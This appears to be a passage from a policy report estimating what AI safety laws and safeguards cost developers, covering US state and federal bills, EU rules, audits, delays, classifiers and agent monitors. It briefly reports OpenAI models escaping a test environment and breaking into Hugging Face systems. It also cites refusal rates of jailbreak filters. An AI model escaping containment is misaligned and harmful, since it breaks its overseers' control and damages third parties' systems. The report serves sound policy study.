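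Lawyers disagree about how much a third state law adds to compliance costs. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state AI laws. But a developer can reuse most of its work across the California, New York and Illinois laws, since one framework can satisfy their similar requirements. California allows 15 days to report most incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so a company can meet the shorter deadline everywhere. The main new expense in Illinois is the audit. Illinois also lets developers comply by following a federal rule that the state finds at least equivalent.

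### What counts as an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI told both the AI Office and the public, and that recent assessments suggest American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events.

The Illinois law supports that concern. It counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that injures nobody could still count if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but that is harder to establish. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, drops the injury requirement, so any loss of control would count and developers would have to file more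 reports.

Incident reports are short. Illinois requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description. Meeting a 72-hour deadline costs more than writing the report, and that cost is fixed, because someone has to watch for incidents and be ready to investigate them even in a year without any.

### Federal bills and licensed verifiers

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft. It would require frameworks and model reports much like those California requires, but would also license private organisations to verify that developers are controlling catastrophic risks. A federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would run the system with up to $100 million a year from Congress. The agency could also collect fees from large developers and the verifiers,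 up to its costs.

Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework proposed so far but opposes it as written, because it would override state laws that specifically regulate AI development for three years. The draft's frontier provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced on July 23 in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). According to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the act would override narrower categories of state law, mainly those on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

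The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. Every frontier developer would report on its models and incidents. Large developers would also write a framework, undergo a yearly audit like the one in Illinois, and pay a fee. The audit would check only whether a developer had followed its own framework. Very large developers would also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety measures are adequate.

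The verifier would report at least twice a year. The developer would have 14 days to answer each report, and the verifier another seven to judge the answer. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would send a further report to the government and publish a redacted copy of the verifier's findings. The government could also order extra assessments after an incident or a substantial change to a model. The cost is still mainly per company, but the work would require permanent staff.

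The bill would protect licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes, which should keep their insurance costs, and perhaps their fees, lower. It would also let the government set minimum requirements for frameworks. The same fixed duty would then cost more, and a developer could no longer comply as cheaply as xAI does in California.

An *emergency order* could cost a developer far more than any audit. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final one would last 90 days unless renewed. The developer would lose its margin on the model's sales during that time, so suspending a more popular model would cost more. But a startup with one model would lose all its sales during a 45-day suspension while still paying its staff, whereas a developer with four equally popular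 models would lose a quarter of its sales if one were suspended.

The government has already forced a suspension without such a law. Bullock describes how it used export controls in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). LegiScan still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee that month (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, had wanted the committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

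### What Anthropic and its chief executive propose

The framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, summarised in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would add three main duties to those in California and New York law: regular reports on a developer's overall risks, a published review by at least one independent evaluator, and a security programme covering the whole development environment. It would also let the government block dangerous models. Most of these duties carry fixed costs, but Anthropic would apply them only to companies with large AI revenues or research budgets, so they would do little to exclude small competitors.

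In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He proposed that developers also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait is a per-model compliance cost that takes the form of slower research instead of a direct expense. It sets research back most when the new model would have sped it up the most.

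Waiting for a regulator can create a similar cost. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposal to require a federal evaluation before each release, with a deadline after which the developer could release the model anyway. The deadline would limit the cost of waiting, but the institute warned that the rule would then have force only if the agency could keep up with every release.

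### Duties whose cost grows with use

The AI Act's rules on generated content are the clearest per-use duties now in force for general-purpose AI. A company that provides a system for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. An organisation that uses such a system to publish a deepfake must tell the audience. The Commission issued draft guidelines on these duties in the summer of 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Building a reliable mark is a fixed cost, and applying it to each image adds a little computing. A developer that only trains a model may pay for neither, unless its customers ask it to build the mark in.

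Under the high-risk rules, systems will have to record events automatically. Both the provider and the organisation using the system will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The storage needed grows with the number of decisions the system handles, such as the loan applications a bank screens.

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The operator also needs a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. Sending a reminder costs almost nothing, but detecting suicidal messages requires checking conversations, which costs more as use grows. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

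Liability also tends to grow with use, because more users mean more chances of harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defect even if it wasn't careless. Member states must apply the new rules to products sold from 9 December 2026. The Illinois law, by contrast, gives individuals no new right to sue but leaves their existing rights unchanged.

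### Per-use costs inside a fixed duty

The frontier laws can make a filter compulsory through a developer's own framework, even though they seem to contain almost only fixed duties. The Illinois and California laws can both penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its framework. If the framework says the developer will filter requests about biological weapons, the developer can be penalised for switching the filter off. It therefore has to pay the filter's per-use cost, although neither law mentions a filter.

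The developer writes the framework, so it chooses how large this cost is. It can change the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that promises expensive filtering takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids, which may discourage detailed promises. Developers have less control over the cost in the EU, where they must reduce systemic risks from a dangerous model whatever their framework says. The Code of Practice lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as one possible measure.

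### Penalties tied to turnover

A company that obeys the law doesn't pay fines, so fines are not a cost of compliance. But the risk of a fine affects whether a company obeys, and whether it stays in a country where it might break a rule by mistake.

Developers of general-purpose models that break the EU's rules face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Above a turnover of €500 million, the maximum grows with the company, reaching €1.5 billion for one with a turnover of €50 billion. Below that threshold, it stays at €15 million, so a startup with a turnover of €10 million could in theory owe one and a half times its yearly sales. This is unlikely, because the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. For most other breaches of the Act, small firms face a maximum of the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount, but that protection doesn't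 extend to fines on model developers. The highest fines in the Act, up to 7% of turnover or €35 million, are for banned practices.

The American laws cap fines at fixed dollar amounts. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002% of that revenue. The FRONTIER Act would also set a limit of $1 million, but it would count each day of a continuing violation separately. A year-long violation could then cost $365 million, which is 0.7% of the same company's annual revenue but 73% for a company with $500 million.

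Suppose a developer could save $20 million a year by skipping its evaluations and had a 10% chance of getting caught. If the fine is $1 million, the expected penalty is only $100,000, so breaking the law saves money. If the fine is instead 3% of turnover, complying is cheaper for any developer with turnover above about $6.7 billion. Anthropic would also tie penalties to global annual revenue and raise them for repeated violations.

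A fine based on worldwide turnover can exceed a company's annual sales in the market where it is fined. A developer with annual sales of €10 billion worldwide and €200 million in the EU risks an EU fine of up to €300 million. If it doubts that it can comply reliably, it may leave the EU even though it could easily afford the evaluations and paperwork.

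## What it costs to evaluate, document and audit one model

The most detailed public estimate of the cost of evaluating, documenting and auditing one large general-purpose model is €0.8 million to €1.4 million, and newer figures for audits would raise that somewhat. This cost has six parts, only some of which recur with every model.

| Part | What the developer pays for | When it recurs |
|---|---|---|
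| Internal evaluation | Staff and computing to test the model for dangerous abilities and try to break its safeguards | With each model |
| Outside evaluation or audit | Independent experts, and staff time to support them | With each model for a test of one system; yearly for an audit of the company |
| Documentation | Technical files, model reports, safety arguments | With each model, though much of the text carries over |
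| Quality management | Written procedures for building, checking and correcting models | Once, plus yearly upkeep |
| Security | Protection of the weights and the development environment | Mostly once for the company, plus yearly upkeep |
| Delay | Sales lost while a finished model waits for release | With each model that has to wait |

Documentation can be a per-company or a per-model cost, depending on the document. A developer writes one safety framework for all its models. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, so each system needs its own. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one that allows for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other tools. The developer would need a new case only when the model's capabilities exceeded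 that allowance, so a developer that releases small updates every few weeks could cover several of them with one document.

### An estimate from 2023

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft AI Act. Article 28b was the strictest version of the rules for general-purpose models under consideration in December 2023, when EU negotiators were about to settle them. The Act that passed has different duties, so the totals are out of date, but the method is still useful because The Future Society published nearly all its assumptions.

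For internal evaluation, The Future Society assumed that a developer would need five extra full-time staff for three months. Three would be operations and legal staff, each paid €200,000 a year. The other two would be researchers who attack the model to find its weaknesses, each paid about €425,000 a year, the highest salary The Future Society found in a job advertisement. The five would cost about €362,500 for the three months. The Future Society also assumed that evaluation takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in training compute, so evaluating a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would take 5.3 months and cost €644,000.

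A standard round of outside evaluation would take a month and cost the developer about €92,000. That covers ten days of expert time at $3,000 a day, a month's work by one and a half of the developer's own staff, and €30,000 in flat fees. A model that failed would need a second round. The Future Society put the chance of failure at 10% for a model at 10²⁴ FLOP and 90% for one at 10²⁶. Each round for the larger model would take three months and cost about €216,000. The expected cost is therefore €92,000 × 1.1, or about €101,000, for the smaller model and €216,000 × 1.9, or about €410,000, for the larger one.

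Finally, it added €360,000 for documentation and quality management at every size, a figure it took from the European Commission's estimates for other kinds of AI.

| | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Investment in the model before compliance | €60.7 million | €1,993 million |
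| Compliance as a share of all investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The share falls because the compliance cost grows by a factor of 1.7 between the two columns, while the investment grows by a factor of 33. A hundredfold increase in compute needs a hundred times as much hardware, but The Future Society assumed that it lengthens internal evaluation by only 78%. That increase may be too small for models with abilities that nobody has tested before. But even if both kinds of evaluation cost ten times as much at 10²⁶ FLOP, the total would be about €10.9 million, or half a percent of the investment.

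The investment figures are more questionable. They include the full price of the chips, although a developer can train several models on the same chips. If four models shared them, compliance would still be only 0.26% of the investment at 10²⁶ FLOP. The figures also include €41 million for a year of staff at every model size, which is half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022. Only six companies had trained models above 10²⁴ FLOP at the time, and a startup can't hire on that scale. For a developer that spends €5 million in total to train a model, the same €823,662 compliance cost would add about 16%.

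The estimate also leaves out the costs of security, fixing the problems that an evaluation finds, running filters after release, and delay. But it includes a whole new quality management system for each model, although a company can reuse most of its existing one. If a second model at 10²⁴ FLOP needed only €30,000 of new documents, compliance for that model would cost about €494,000. A company with many models would therefore pay less per model than a company with one.

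The Future Society, which called the costs "negligible", wanted stricter rules for these models and so had a reason to prefer low figures. But it assumed San Francisco salaries and used the most demanding draft of the law, both of which raised the total. Its conclusion holds well for the companies it studied but provides little evidence about smaller ones.

### What an outside audit buys

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of audit, each giving more confidence in the result than the last. They describe their prices as loose estimates with "very high uncertainty".

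| Level | What the auditors do | Rough price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test one system for a few weeks or months, mainly through an API, and rely heavily on what the company tells them | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Spend months repeating some of the company's own tests, reading internal records and interviewing staff | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Oversee the company for several years, with full access to its models and decisions | Several million dollars a year |
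| 4 | Verify continuously, with methods meant to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

These prices are much higher than The Future Society's. At $3,000 a day, even $300,000 would buy 100 days of expert time, ten times what The Future Society allowed for a standard round. Part of the difference is in the work, since a level 1 auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities and also looks at how the company makes decisions about the system. If a level 1 audit at $600,000 replaced the outside evaluation in the 2023 estimate, the total at 10²⁴ FLOP would rise to about €1.3 million, or 2% of the investment. With a level 2 audit at $1 million, the total at 10²⁶ FLOP would be about €1.9 million, or 0.1% of the investment.

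A level 1 audit covers a single system, so a developer pays again for each one, whereas levels 3 and 4 cover the whole company all year. A developer that released eight models a year would pay $2.4 million to $4.8 million for level 1 audits, perhaps as much as it would pay for continuous oversight. A startup with one model would pay $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1 but several million dollars a year for level 3. Stricter auditing would therefore cost the startup much more than level 1, while the larger developer may pay about the same for either.

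Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When they wrote in January 2026, level 3 looked very difficult and level 4 infeasible. Many of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies or promote such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work better than most but would also benefit from a law requiring it. Automation could make audits cheaper, though Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors may spend the savings on more testing as the stakes rise.

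The yearly audit in Illinois may cost less than any of these, because the auditor doesn't have to test a model. Bullock notes that the law requires only "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and an auditor with demonstrated competence. Auditors could interpret those words very differently and charge very different fees.

### The dispute over the EU's figures

The best-known cost estimates for the AI Act are for high-risk applications, such as software that screens job applicants. They are a poor guide to the cost of compliance for a frontier model, but people quote them in arguments about AI regulation. The Future Society also took its figure for quality management from them.

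The European Commission's own cost estimates were low. The annex to its *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) lists €6,000 to €7,000 to make an application comply, €3,000 to €7,500 to verify it, and €5,000 to €8,000 in recurring costs. The board, which reviews impact assessments before the Commission proposes a law, rejected the first draft of the assessment in December 2020, partly because it didn't make clear whether fixed costs would keep small firms out of the market. The board approved a revised draft in 2021 but still complained that it neither justified its cost levels nor gave their sources, which made it hard to judge whether the fixed costs would be prohibitive.

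The think tank CEPS and two consultancies gave higher figures in a study written to support the assessment. *The AI Act*, by Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, reproduces the study's calculation for an average AI system, which cost €170,000 to develop. Compliance would require 343 hours of staff time at €32 an hour, €500 of extra data, €5,000 of security testing and €12,800 a year for a fifth of one person's time. The total is €29,277, or 17% of the development cost.

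Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) gave a much larger estimate, that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that called the proposal the most restrictive AI regulation in the world. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had misused its study by applying its 17% figure to all AI spending. CEPS had assumed that only 10% of systems would count as high-risk, and that many companies already did part of the work.

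The study's yearly figures show how much these assumptions matter. The first row below matches Mueller's total, and each later row changes one assumption.

| Assumptions | Cost, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| Every AI system must comply, and no company already does any of the work | €31.3 billion |
| Only 10% of systems must comply | €3.1 billion |
| Companies also get credit for work they already do | €2.4 billion |
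| The AI market also grows as slowly as the lower forecast | €1.0 billion |

Mueller's €31 billion is therefore not a reasonable estimate of what the Act would cost. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association whose members would benefit from lighter rules, later estimated the cost at €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

Mueller's other claim, that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, is easier to defend. CEPS estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, and Mueller probably added the yearly cost to the higher setup figure. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff said they left this cost out because most companies making AI already had a quality management system, so including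 it would be "misleading". A company that makes medical devices may already have one, but a new software startup probably doesn't and would have to pay for it.

The Commission made the same argument about accuracy and robustness, saying companies have to provide them anyway to sell their products. Mueller told Tech Monitor that if this were true, it would undermine the need for the law. The Commission replied that it couldn't leave safety and fundamental rights to companies' good will. A law can be worth having even if most companies already do what it requires, because it binds the few that don't.

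In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson (2021) criticise the Commission for excluding some categories of cost that its supporting study had included, and Mueller for treating the Commission's document and the study as one.

The study's method can also overstate costs for small firms. It divides the value of the AI market by €170,000 to estimate the number of AI systems, then assumes a compliance cost of €29,277 for each. Pellegrino and colleagues applied this method to an imaginary company with 150 employees and revenue of €23.2 million, and got almost €4 million, or 17% of revenue. When they instead added up the software and staff time the company would need, they got €301,200. Help from publicly backed innovation centres reduced that to €229,444.

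The first method in effect assumes that the company builds about 136 separate systems. That might be right for a firm that makes a new system for every customer, but a firm that sells one system to 136 customers has to document it only once. By assuming that compliance costs rise with sales, the method treats a fixed cost as something like a per-use cost, and so leaves out the advantage large sellers have.

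### Hours of paperwork in American estimates

American estimates usually count hours. For *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked several chatbots to read New York's RAISE Act as it stood in June 2025 and estimate the work for a frontier developer. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $56.40 an hour, a rate that California's economists used for a mix of clerks, compliance officers and lawyers, the first year would cost $60,000 to $158,000. If lawyers did all the work at $100.61 an hour, it could cost up to $283,000. The draft also required regular outside audits, and the hourly estimates may not include the auditor's fee.

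Official estimates are lower. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. According to *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, the bureau expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about $19,000 at the California rate. Three business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bureau's estimate was far too low. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year, at least 30 times as much.

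In the same article, from March 2025, Rinehart had three chatbots estimate the burden of complying with this rule and two new California privacy rules. Their estimates were mostly higher than the official ones, and Rinehart concluded that agencies may systematically underestimate the burden. This evidence is weak because nobody had recorded the hours companies actually spent, so the estimates could not be checked, and the chatbots may have repeated what industry groups had already said in public. Rinehart, who opposed the New York bill, calls the estimates "heroic" and treats them as a gut check.

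Official figures are also unreliable, but they can be too high or too low. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork burdens. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. An error in an official estimate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the true cost is higher.

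Rinehart's highest figure for New York is below the lowest price for a level 1 audit. Writing reports is a small part of the cost of complying with a frontier law unless the law also requires new tests.

Security probably costs more than paperwork. The economists who assessed California's privacy rules expected businesses to spend $2 billion on cybersecurity audits and $207 million on risk assessments in the first year. The audits only check protections, which companies must buy separately. The rules cover ordinary businesses that hold personal data, and a frontier developer that needs to protect its weights from skilled thieves would pay much more than the average business.

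### The cost of delay

If a developer has to finish an evaluation before it can release a model, it also loses sales while it waits. The cost of the delay is

delay cost = weeks of delay × (weekly margin with the new model − weekly margin without it)

where the margin is again the revenue left after the cost of serving users. The second term matters because customers can often keep using an older model in the meantime.

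Suppose a level 2 audit costs $1 million and delays a release by 13 weeks. A large developer whose new model would add $10 million a week loses $130 million to the delay, so the auditor's fee is less than 1% of its total cost. A startup whose model would add $20,000 a week loses $260,000, about a quarter of the fee. The delay and the fee cost the same for a model that would add about $77,000 a week, or $4 million a year. Large developers should therefore care more about how long an audit takes, and small ones about the fee.

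A developer bears the cost of delay once per model, as it does the cost of an audit, but the cost of delay grows with expected revenue, as per-use costs do. It is therefore no larger a share of sales for a small developer than for a large one, but the small developer may still run out of money first. A startup with $1 million in the bank, no revenue and monthly costs of $400,000 would fail before a 13-week audit ended, even if its model was certain to make a profit later.

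The formula is right only if the developer loses the sales for good. If customers buy 13 weeks later instead, the developer loses only the use of the money for that time, which at 15% a year is about 4% of the model's profit. But if a better model will replace this one a year from now regardless, the delay removes a quarter of this model's time on sale. The second case is probably closer to the truth in a market where developers release new models every few months.

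The Future Society expected outside evaluation of a model at 10²⁶ FLOP to take an average of 5.7 months, allowing for the chance of failure, though a developer could do some other work during that time. State laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require a developer to wait for an auditor's approval, so for now the delay before release comes mainly from the developer's own tests. The proposed federal pre-release tests and Amodei's proposed waiting period would add to that delay.

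A government can also stop a model that is already on sale. An export-control order issued on 12 June 2026 took Claude Fable 5 off the market. According to Bullock, the government acted because of a vulnerability in the model, seemed to have been caught by surprise, and gave Anthropic no due process. It used powers that Congress did not design for frontier AI. The order had nothing to do with Anthropic's size, and the same worry about a startup's model could have led to the same result. An exemption for low-revenue developers would not have protected the startup, because the order didn't come from an AI safety law.

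A developer can't plan for a suspension order the way it can plan for an audit. If a model had a 2% chance each year of a 45-day suspension, the expected cost would be about 0.25% of its yearly margin. But investors in a company that depends on one model may ask for a higher return because of the risk.

### How much of the spending is new

Frontier developers already pay for much of this work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers American and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the stricter state bills failed and that the more modest ones that became law mirror what the industry was already doing. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, also wrote that the bill would require few changes from most AI companies. He had reason to describe the burden as light, but the CSIS finding is consistent with his claim.

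The Future Society tried to count only additional work, so its five evaluators were on top of the teams that large developers already employed in 2023. More companies have adopted safety frameworks since then, and some of that additional work may now be normal practice. If so, a law requiring it today would add less than the €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model for those companies. A newcomer without an evaluation team would also have to pay for the work that The Future Society left out.

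Voluntary spending may also fall short of what customers would want. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies an AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies with chatbots. When the developer makes the model safer, all its customers benefit, but it can't collect the full value in fees, so it may spend less on safety than would maximize the whole industry's profit. The companies that use the model tend to spend too much by the same standard, because each wants fewer accidents than its competitors.

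In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety makes the AI safer, but a strict one lowers profits and could drive the developer out of the market. The model covers everyday failures such as bad advice and offensive replies. For catastrophic risks, the gap between the private and public benefits of safety is probably wider, since most of the people harmed would be neither the developer's customers nor those customers' own customers. Without a law, developers may therefore be least likely to pay for the tests that matter most to the public, and a law requiring those tests would add their full cost to the developer's expenses.

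## What it costs to safeguard each use of a model

In early 2025, Anthropic estimated that filtering every exchange with its model added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. By January 2026, the company had cut that to roughly 1%. The costs of several other duties also grow with use, and each is measured in its own unit.

| Duty | Unit that drives the cost | What the firm pays for |
|---|---|---|
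| Filtering | Token | Computing to check messages and answers |
| Monitoring agents | Token and step | A check each time the agent acts |
| Logging | Token stored, and months kept | Storage |
| Identity checks | New user | A fee or staff time |
| Human review | Flagged exchange | Reviewers' time |
| Labelling output | Image, recording or text | Computing to add the mark |
| Liability or insurance | Incident | Damages or premiums |

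Filters also refuse some harmless requests, and the lost sales are a further cost of use.

### What filters add to the computing bill

Anthropic's filters, called *constitutional classifiers*, are AI models trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one to check users' messages and another to check the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They estimated the 23.7% increase in the cost of running the model by applying token costs to a random sample of real queries and assuming an efficient set-up. The filters also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. That increase was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's announcement of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

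The newer system is cheaper because few exchanges reach the expensive check. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, screen all traffic with a *probe*, a small formula that reads the model's own internal calculations. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier. The cost per exchange is

filter cost = *a* + *e* × *b*

where *a* is the cost of the first check, *e* the share of exchanges that go on to the second, and *b* the cost of the second. In an intermediate version, the first check was a small AI model that cost a third of *b*, and about 10% of traffic went further, for a total of 0.43*b*. A probe costs almost nothing, so the final version costs about 0.055*b*, an eighth as much.

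| Version | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of messages and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One larger check of the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small model first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a larger model | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The first row shows a later build of the 2025 design, which explains why it refused less than the original. The final version refused slightly more than the two before it, so some of the reduction in computing came with extra refusals. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, which would make the rate of wrongful refusals lower than 0.05%.

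Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that filtering traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, a large model, adds roughly 1% to the cost of running it. The percentage would be higher for a small model, because nearly all the added cost comes from the second classifier, which costs the same whatever model it guards. For a model that is ten times cheaper to run, the same filter would add about 10%.

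Other measurements vary widely. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing in some launches. By the same measure, Anthropic's 2025 filters took 19%. *PGuard* (2026) finds that running a second large model as a guard can multiply the cost of serving by 2.7, while a guard built into the model adds 3.6% for text and 1.9% for inputs that include images. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes for Google's Gemini cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as checks by a language model. Passing 8% of cases to a language model reduced errors further, though the margins of error were wide.

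A firm can use a probe only if it has access to the internal calculations of the model it monitors. The savings reported in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) assume this access is free. A developer or host has access, but an application builder that rents a model through an API normally doesn't, and has to run or buy a separate filter. The developer of an open-weight model also can't run a probe on copies other people have downloaded.

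### The price of a million checks

Small classifiers cost very little per check. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) timed several in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* and estimated what each would cost at Amazon's cloud rental prices. Gemma-2B took 48.5 milliseconds per request, so a million requests would take about 13.5 hours and cost about $14 at $1.006 an hour. These costs are rough because the researchers tested on different machines from the ones they priced. They also measured how many attempts to get around a model's safety training each classifier caught, both from sources it had trained on and from new ones.

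| Classifier | Cost per million requests | Caught, familiar sources | Caught, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | $0.17 | 95.5% | 27.0% |
| LightGBM | $2.77 | 95.9% | 26.0% |
| Mamba-130M | $6.80 | 95.6% | 97.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | $7.68 | 95.5% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-2B | $13.54 | 97.1% | 66.5% |

The two cheapest classifiers missed nearly three quarters of the attempts from new sources, so a law that only required "a filter" could cost almost nothing and achieve little. Mamba-130M did much better than Gemma-2B at half the running cost, perhaps because it trained on about a million examples, while the others had about 30,000. If so, a higher fixed cost produced a better filter with a lower per-use cost.

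These prices assume that the machine is always busy. At $1.006 an hour, it costs about $8,800 a year and could check about 650 million requests a year with Gemma-2B. A startup that kept the machine on all year but checked only 10 million requests would pay about $880 per million instead of $13.54. It could avoid this higher cost by paying a supplier for each token.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is a ready-made filter that classifies messages according to a written policy. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, lists it at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. At those prices, checking a 1,000-token question and a 500-token answer against a 1,000-token policy costs about $218 per million exchanges if the filter writes 100 tokens of reasoning each time.

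*GradReason* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5's list prices as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, a million of these exchanges would bring in $14,000, and the filter would cost 1.6% of that revenue. For Claude Sonnet 5, which is half the price, the filter would cost 3.1% of revenue. For a model priced at 10 cents per million input tokens and 40 cents per million output tokens, a million exchanges would bring in only $300, and the filter would cost 73% of revenue.

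A poor choice of filter can cost far more. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) tested the safety toolkit NeMo Guardrails in a set-up that called a language model several times per query. This set-up cost $12.50 per thousand queries and took over a second per query. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) finds that computing time and energy use rise with the number of tokens a safeguard generates, so a filter that only outputs a score is usually cheaper than one that writes out its reasoning.

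### Agents, people and accidents

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files and running code. A monitor may need earlier steps to detect that a later one is dangerous. If an agent takes 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each and the monitor rereads everything at each step, it processes about 5 million tokens. At 7.5 cents per million tokens, that costs 38 cents per task. If the monitor stores its earlier work and reads only the new tokens, it processes 100,000 tokens and costs less than a cent.

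Monitoring also slows agents down. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds per check for a system in commercial use. A task with 400 sequential checks would take up to 10 seconds longer.

Logging costs much less. The text of a million 1,500-token exchanges is about 6 gigabytes. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing it for six months would cost 72 cents. The larger expense is probably the fixed cost of a system that lets staff search the logs and keeps them secure. Labelling output is also cheap per item if it takes little computing time. Adding a mark that took as long as a Gemma-2B check would cost about $14 per million images.

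The cost of an identity check per exchange depends on how much each user uses the product. Suppose a check costs $1. If a user has 1,000 exchanges, the check adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each, but if a user leaves after ten, it adds 10 cents to each. Requiring these checks therefore costs the most per exchange for a new product with many curious visitors and few regular customers.

Human review can cost more than the filter that triggers it. If a reviewer earns $40 an hour and spends three minutes on each case, a review costs $2. If the filter flags 0.05% of exchanges, a million exchanges produce 500 cases and cost $1,000 to review, more than four times the $218 for the ready-made filter. A firm could cut the review cost to $100 by sending only a tenth of the cases to reviewers, but it would rely on software for the rest.

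Expected liability is the chance of an incident multiplied by its cost. If one exchange in 100 million leads to a $100,000 claim, a firm can expect to pay $1,000 per million exchanges. A developer with 100 billion exchanges a year would face about 1,000 claims and could budget $100 million for them. A startup with 10 million exchanges would expect to pay only $10,000 a year on average, but it would have about a one in ten chance of a $100,000 claim. Insurance could replace this risk with a steady premium, although an insurer might charge a startup with no track record more than its expected claims.

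### Wrongful refusals

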